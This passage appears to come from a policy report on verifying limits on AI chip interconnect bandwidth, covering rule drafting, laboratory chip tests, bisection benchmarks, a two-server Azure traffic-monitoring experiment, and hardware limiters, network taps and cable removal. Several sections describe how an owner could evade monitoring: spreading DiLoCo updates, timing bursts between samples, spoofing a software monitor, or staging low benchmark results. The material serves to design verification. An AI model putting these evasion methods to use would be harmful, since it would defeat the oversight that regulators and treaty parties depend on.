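2. Each link counts at the highest rate that its hardware supports, including any rate that new software or a licence key could enable, without deductions for addressing, error correction or congestion.
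3. The manufacturer must report separate figures for links to other AI chips, for network ports and for links to host processors. If several chips share a network port, each counts an equal share. Data that passes through a host processor to a network port counts once, at the port.
4. All the dies in one package make up one chip. The manufacturer must also report the number of processor dies in the package and the bandwidth between them.
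5. The total bandwidth of a domain is the sum of its chips' bandwidths to other chips in that domain. Spare chips count, and switch ports do not.
6. The bisection bandwidth of a group is the lowest one-way rate across any equal split of its chips, including every network that joins them. If software can change the topology, the configuration with the highest bisection bandwidth counts.

The first clause departs from the January 2026 rule, which adds both directions together. Keeping BIS's convention would spare exporters a conversion and work just as well for a limit on chips. But the formulas for bisection and boundary bandwidth use one direction, as does the older US legal limit of 2 GB/s per link. Using the same convention for every threshold in the rule matters more than which convention is chosen.

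The second clause uses the nominal rate, which slightly overstates what a chip can do. Measuring usable bandwidth instead would give results that vary with the software and message size, and manufacturers would have a reason to submit results from a badly tuned test.

The third clause is there because a single sum can hide the links that matter most. Under this wording, NVIDIA would report 900 GB/s between a GB200 chip and other AI chips, 50 GB/s through the chip's network port, and a third figure for the host link. An official could then set one limit inside the rack and another at its boundary. The drafter could copy the 2026 rule for memory that a chip reaches through one of these links.

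The package rule in the fourth clause matches both the 2026 rule and how vendors now sell their products. The extra disclosure would show officials when a manufacturer puts more dies into each package to get around a cap.

The last clause is the hardest to apply, because the best configuration of a large network with optical switches may be unknown. For such networks, the drafter would have to either accept a calculated upper limit or name a standard configuration for the owner to report.

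## What an inspector can measure without the network design

An inspector can check bandwidth per chip and bandwidth per unit of compute on a sample chip. To check total domain bandwidth, the inspector also has to count the chips. For boundary bandwidth, the inspector can either count the ports and cables or put a meter on them. Checking bisection bandwidth requires either the wiring plan or a test run on the owner's whole machine.

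### Testing sample chips in a laboratory

The January 2026 export rule already requires tests of per-chip bandwidth. Before an exporter can ship chips to China or Macau under the rule's case-by-case licensing, an independent laboratory must confirm their interconnect bandwidth, TPP, memory bandwidth and memory capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allows the lab to test a representative sample from each shipment. The lab chooses the sample, so the exporter can't submit only compliant chips.

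The lab must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party. BIS can disqualify a lab at any time, and exporters who use that lab then lose the case-by-case review until they choose another lab. But the exporter still selects and pays the lab, which gives the lab some reason to be lenient. A treaty would also need labs that every signatory trusted, and China would be very unlikely to accept a list of American labs.

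The rule sets no sample size. All chips of one model share a design, so one genuine sample is enough to check it. A larger sample protects against shipments that mix in faster chips. If 50 chips in a shipment of 1,000 were faster than declared, the lab would have to test about 60 at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only ten were faster, it would have to test about 260.

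BIS also leaves the test method to the lab. The lab can find a chip's nominal bandwidth by counting its links and checking the nominal rate of each one. The more obvious test is to connect several sample chips, send data over all their links at once and add up the rates, but this measures usable bandwidth, which was a fifth below the nominal figure on DeepSeek's H800s. With the same loss, a chip with a nominal 250 GB/s would test at 200 GB/s and could pass as a slower product.

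### Links limited in firmware

A speed test shows that a chip can reach a certain rate, but it doesn't rule out a higher one. This matters for products such as the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made by disabling some links on existing designs.

Whether a buyer could restore a disabled link depends on how the manufacturer disabled it. If the limit is set in firmware, the chip's built-in software, the buyer could in principle remove it by installing different firmware, although many chips accept only firmware digitally signed by the manufacturer. A permanent change to the silicon is much harder to undo, and a buyer can't restore a link if the package has no wiring for it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) make a similar point about whole networks in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, where they note that limits in networking equipment are easier to change than limits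 built in at the factory.

The speed test gives the same result however the manufacturer disabled the link, so the lab would need design documents to tell a temporary limit from a permanent one. The 2026 rule gives BIS a clue, because applicants must explain any changes to a model's specifications since its launch. But the rule's definition of interconnect bandwidth omits the 2022 phrase "programmable to have", which covered links that software could switch back on. A cap that relies on laboratory tests should restore that phrase and require the manufacturer to show how it disabled the links.

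### Measuring compute and counting ports

For a cap on bandwidth per unit of compute, the lab can measure the arithmetic rate on the same sample chips. The 2026 rule requires each measured figure to be at or below the declared value, which works when a manufacturer would gain by understating its chip's performance. Under a ratio cap, the manufacturer would gain by overstating the arithmetic rate, so the lab would instead have to confirm that the chip reaches the declared rate.

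To check total domain bandwidth, the inspector multiplies the tested per-chip figure by the number of chips in the domain. This is easy when the domain is a single 72-chip rack. Google's Ironwood domains can contain 9,216 chips in many racks, so the inspector would have to follow the cables to find where the domain ends or trust the owner's account. Multiplying by the number of chips in the whole building instead gives an upper limit on the domain's bandwidth.

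Checking a boundary cap on capacity requires counting network ports. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, each compute tray in one of its systems has four ConnectX-8 network adapters and a BlueField-3 card that speeds up storage. A rack with 18 such trays would have 72 adapters and 18 cards. At 100 GB/s each, the adapters alone could carry 7.2 TB/s across the boundary.

Counting ports to find their capacity isn't enough if the cap applies to traffic, because the owner may use only a tiny part of that capacity. The inspector then needs a meter on every port. If the limit is 1 MB/s, a single port without a meter could carry 100,000 times that much. Lucid Computing therefore proposes that inspectors open every server at least once to look for undeclared network parts, particularly wireless ones.

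### Estimating bisection bandwidth with random pairs

An inspector without the wiring plan can estimate bisection bandwidth with a benchmark. The benchmark randomly splits the chips into two halves and pairs each chip in one half with a chip in the other. All the pairs exchange data in both directions at once, and the benchmark adds up the rates from the first half to the second. It repeats this with many other random splits and averages the results.

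The test itself is quick. If each pair exchanges 1 GB at 50 GB/s, a thousand rounds take 20 seconds at full speed. Preparing for it takes longer and requires cooperation from the owner, who has to stop all other work on the machine, install the inspector's software and provide a complete list of chips.

The average can be much higher than the true bisection bandwidth, which is the lowest rate across any equal split of the chips. The table compares the two for the sixteen-chip example from the first section.

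| Topology | Bisection bandwidth (one way) | Average over random pairs (one way) |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.4 TB/s | about 0.75 TB/s at best |
| 4 by 4 torus | 0.8 TB/s | about 1.5 TB/s at best |
| Two layers of switches, 2:1 oversubscription | 1.6 TB/s | about 2.9 TB/s |
| Non-blocking switch | 3.2 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s |

The ring and torus estimates depend on how many links the data crosses on the way to a randomly chosen partner. If all pairs run equally fast and the traffic spreads evenly over the links:

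average one-way rate ≈ total domain bandwidth ÷ (2 × average number of links crossed)

The total is 6.4 TB/s in both cases. Data crosses 4.3 links on average in the ring and 2.1 in the torus.

The oversubscribed tree and the non-blocking switch get almost the same benchmark result, although the tree has half the bisection bandwidth. Almost half the chips in the tree have a partner under the same lower switch, so the links to the upper switches slow the traffic in only about 30 per cent of random pairings. The inspector could use the lowest result instead of the average, because in about 2 per cent of random pairings every chip's partner is under the other lower switch, and the test gives the correct 1.6 TB/s. With thousands of chips, such a pairing would practically never occur by chance.

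A better method is to start by timing messages between pairs of chips. Messages usually arrive sooner between chips under the same switch, so the inspector can work out which groups of chips are close together and then test the splits that separate those groups. This reveals part of the wiring plan, so an owner who wants to keep the design secret may object.

An owner could also stage a low result by slowing the ports, switching off some of the upper links or running other traffic during the test. On a machine with optical switches, the owner could choose a topology with low bisection bandwidth and change it back after the inspector leaves. A high result is much harder to fake if the inspector controls the test software and its clock. The benchmark can therefore show that a machine exceeds a cap, but not that it complies. To establish an upper limit on the machine's bandwidth, the inspector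 needs the wiring plan or a physical count of the cables.

### The experiment with two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested whether the traffic between servers is enough to tell training from inference. They used two servers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 chips. The chips in each server exchanged data at about 32 GB/s through the host's standard connections, without NVLink, and a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link joined the servers. A monitoring program on each server reported the server's network counters every 15 seconds.

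They trained Llama 3.1 8B and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion parameters. They spread each model's parameters over all four chips, so the servers had to exchange parameters as well as gradients in every step. For inference, they generated text with Llama 2 70B, images with Stable Diffusion XL and five-second videos with Wan2.2. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B using DiLoCo, with the servers exchanging updates every 500 steps.

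| Workload | Traffic between the servers | Compared with a 1 MB/s limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB/s | 2,000 to 3,000 times the limit |
| DiLoCo training | spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s, otherwise none | 150 to 200 times the limit |
| Text inference | about 10 kB/s | 1 per cent |
| Image generation | peaks near 700 kB/s | 70 per cent |
| Video generation | bursts below 1 MB/s, further apart than for images | below the limit |

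Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed the 1 MB/s limit after looking at these results, so it isn't surprising that it separates training from inference. Their estimate for a much larger model also puts training far above inference, which makes the result more convincing. They conclude that a hard 1 MB/s limit would prevent the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

The margin for images is small. The test produced one image every two seconds at 700 kB/s, or about 1.4 MB per image. At that size, 1 MB/s would allow about 0.7 images per second for the whole server. The monitor also raised an alert if a server sent more than 2 GB in an hour, an average of 0.56 MB/s. A server that sent images at 700 kB/s for a full hour would trigger this alert.

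DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still detected the spikes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this a naive attempt at evasion. An owner who spread the 100 GB evenly could send it in 28 hours under a limit of 1 MB/s, or in 50 hours under a limit of 2 GB per hour. The ordinary run took about an hour and a half to send its 10 TB at 2 GB/s. The limits would slow a small DiLoCo run by perhaps 20 to 35 times, which is a serious delay, but the run would still finish in about two days.

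An owner could also evade the 15-second sampling by timing short bursts to fall between samples. In ten seconds, the Ethernet link can carry 125 GB. The hourly total would still reveal such a burst, so an accurate count of all bytes sent matters more than frequent sampling, and a hard limit doesn't depend on sampling.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin stress that their models were small and that companies often serve models on dozens of chips. Their text test also used only one request every two seconds. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya uses DeepSeek's published figures to estimate that 256 H100-generation chips could generate 385,000 tokens per second. The usual format for streaming answers to customers uses about 250 bytes per token, or 96 MB/s in total, which is nearly 100 times the proposed limit. At two bytes per token, the service would need only 0.8 MB/s.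 The operator could comply by adding the formatting outside the monitored group, so a limit has to specify where the meter goes.

Loading a model also exceeds the limit. At 1 MB/s, the 140 GB of Llama 2 70B would take 39 hours to load.

The monitor's main weakness is that it is software running on the owner's machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable" because the owner controls both the measurement and the report. The monitor also covered only the main Ethernet link and the connections inside each server. A complete monitor would have to include every network card and the management network.

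### Limiters, taps and unplugged cables

Equipment outside the owner's control would make the measurements more trustworthy. The table compares the main options.

| Method | Stated readiness | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware limiter | Scher and Thiergart estimated less than two years in 2024; Lucid Computing has not built its design | the limiter's setting and possibly the amount of traffic |
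| Tap on a data centre's outside links | parts are on sale, but Cankaya calls for a first pilot | fingerprints of the data, with later checks of the data itself in a secure facility |
| Tap on links between chips | optical links need more engineering; copper links need at least a year before manufacturing can start | fingerprints or samples of the data that chips exchange |
| Removing cables | possible now | the physical layout of the chips and cables |

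Scher and Thiergart propose a limiter with a two-position physical switch, such as 1 Mbit/s for inference and 400 Gbit/s for ordinary use. Security cameras and occasional inspections could confirm the position, so the inspector would not need access to the owner's code, data or model. The fast position is necessary because loading Llama 3.1 405B at 1 Mbit/s would take about 75 days. They suggest allowing the fast position once every 48 hours.

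At 400 Gbit/s, the model loads in about 16 seconds, but a group could use that time to send a full set of gradients to other groups. An exchange every two days is far too rare for ordinary training and much rarer than in the DiLoCo test, but a safer limiter would allow fast transfers only into the group.

AMD already sells suitable hardware, a network processor that can sit in the middle of a link, draw only power from the server and work without any software on the server. The owner's operating system therefore couldn't switch off a limiter built this way. But administrators manage the processor over the network, so the inspector would have to control that access.

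Lucid Computing suggests that two parties who distrust each other could each make a limiter and install both on the same link. Its design doesn't require access to model parameters or unencrypted customer data, although Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that traffic volumes could still reveal something about the models. The chips inside each group may only run inference, so developers would have to run a model's web searches and other tools elsewhere.

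A network tap copies the traffic on a link without stopping it. A tap would only have to count bytes to enforce a bandwidth cap, but Cankaya wants it to provide evidence of what the chips are computing. The tap would send the inspector a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing it. The owner would keep the data, and the inspector could later ask for the data behind a particular hash. A secure facility would then check whether that data matched the computation the owner had declared, so protecting trade secrets would depend on the security of both the facility and the tap.

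Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a tap for a data centre's outside links. An optical splitter lets the owner see everything the tap sends to the inspector and confirm that it sends only hashes. The tap also rewrites the addressing information around each piece of data and changes the data's timing, to prevent the owner from hiding messages in either. They estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

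Cankaya estimates the cost of taps on the outside links at less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to record trading traffic. Taps on optical links between chips would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent and would probably record only random samples.

Copper links are the hardest to tap, because a simple splitter works only on light. An electronic tap has to read the signal and send it on, which requires help from the makers of the switches or signal repeaters. Racks such as the NVL72 use copper inside, so taps would miss their fastest traffic. A tap between Google's largest pods could also miss an entire training run, because the run could fit inside one pod of more than 9,000 chips. Taps therefore suit a boundary cap with small groups better than a cap on bandwidth inside a domain.

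Removing cables requires no new equipment and reveals nothing about the owner's traffic or software. It is also the only case in which an inspector can check bisection bandwidth by eye, because a machine's bisection bandwidth is zero if no cable or wireless device joins two halves of it.

Inference still needs some connection, and Scher and Thiergart note that even a standard Ethernet cable usually carries at least 1 Gbit/s, 1,000 times their suggested limit. They cite an experiment in which models with a billion parameters trained efficiently over 500 Mbit/s connections, although the result may not hold for much larger models. So replacing fast cables with ordinary ones may not be enough without a bandwidth limiter.

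An owner can also plug the fast cables back in, so the inspector would need cameras or seals on the empty ports. Limiters are also reversible if a government decides to leave the treaty. Scher and Thiergart consider this reversibility an advantage when countries agree to relax the limits, but they warn that a treaty meant to last for decades would need something more permanent.
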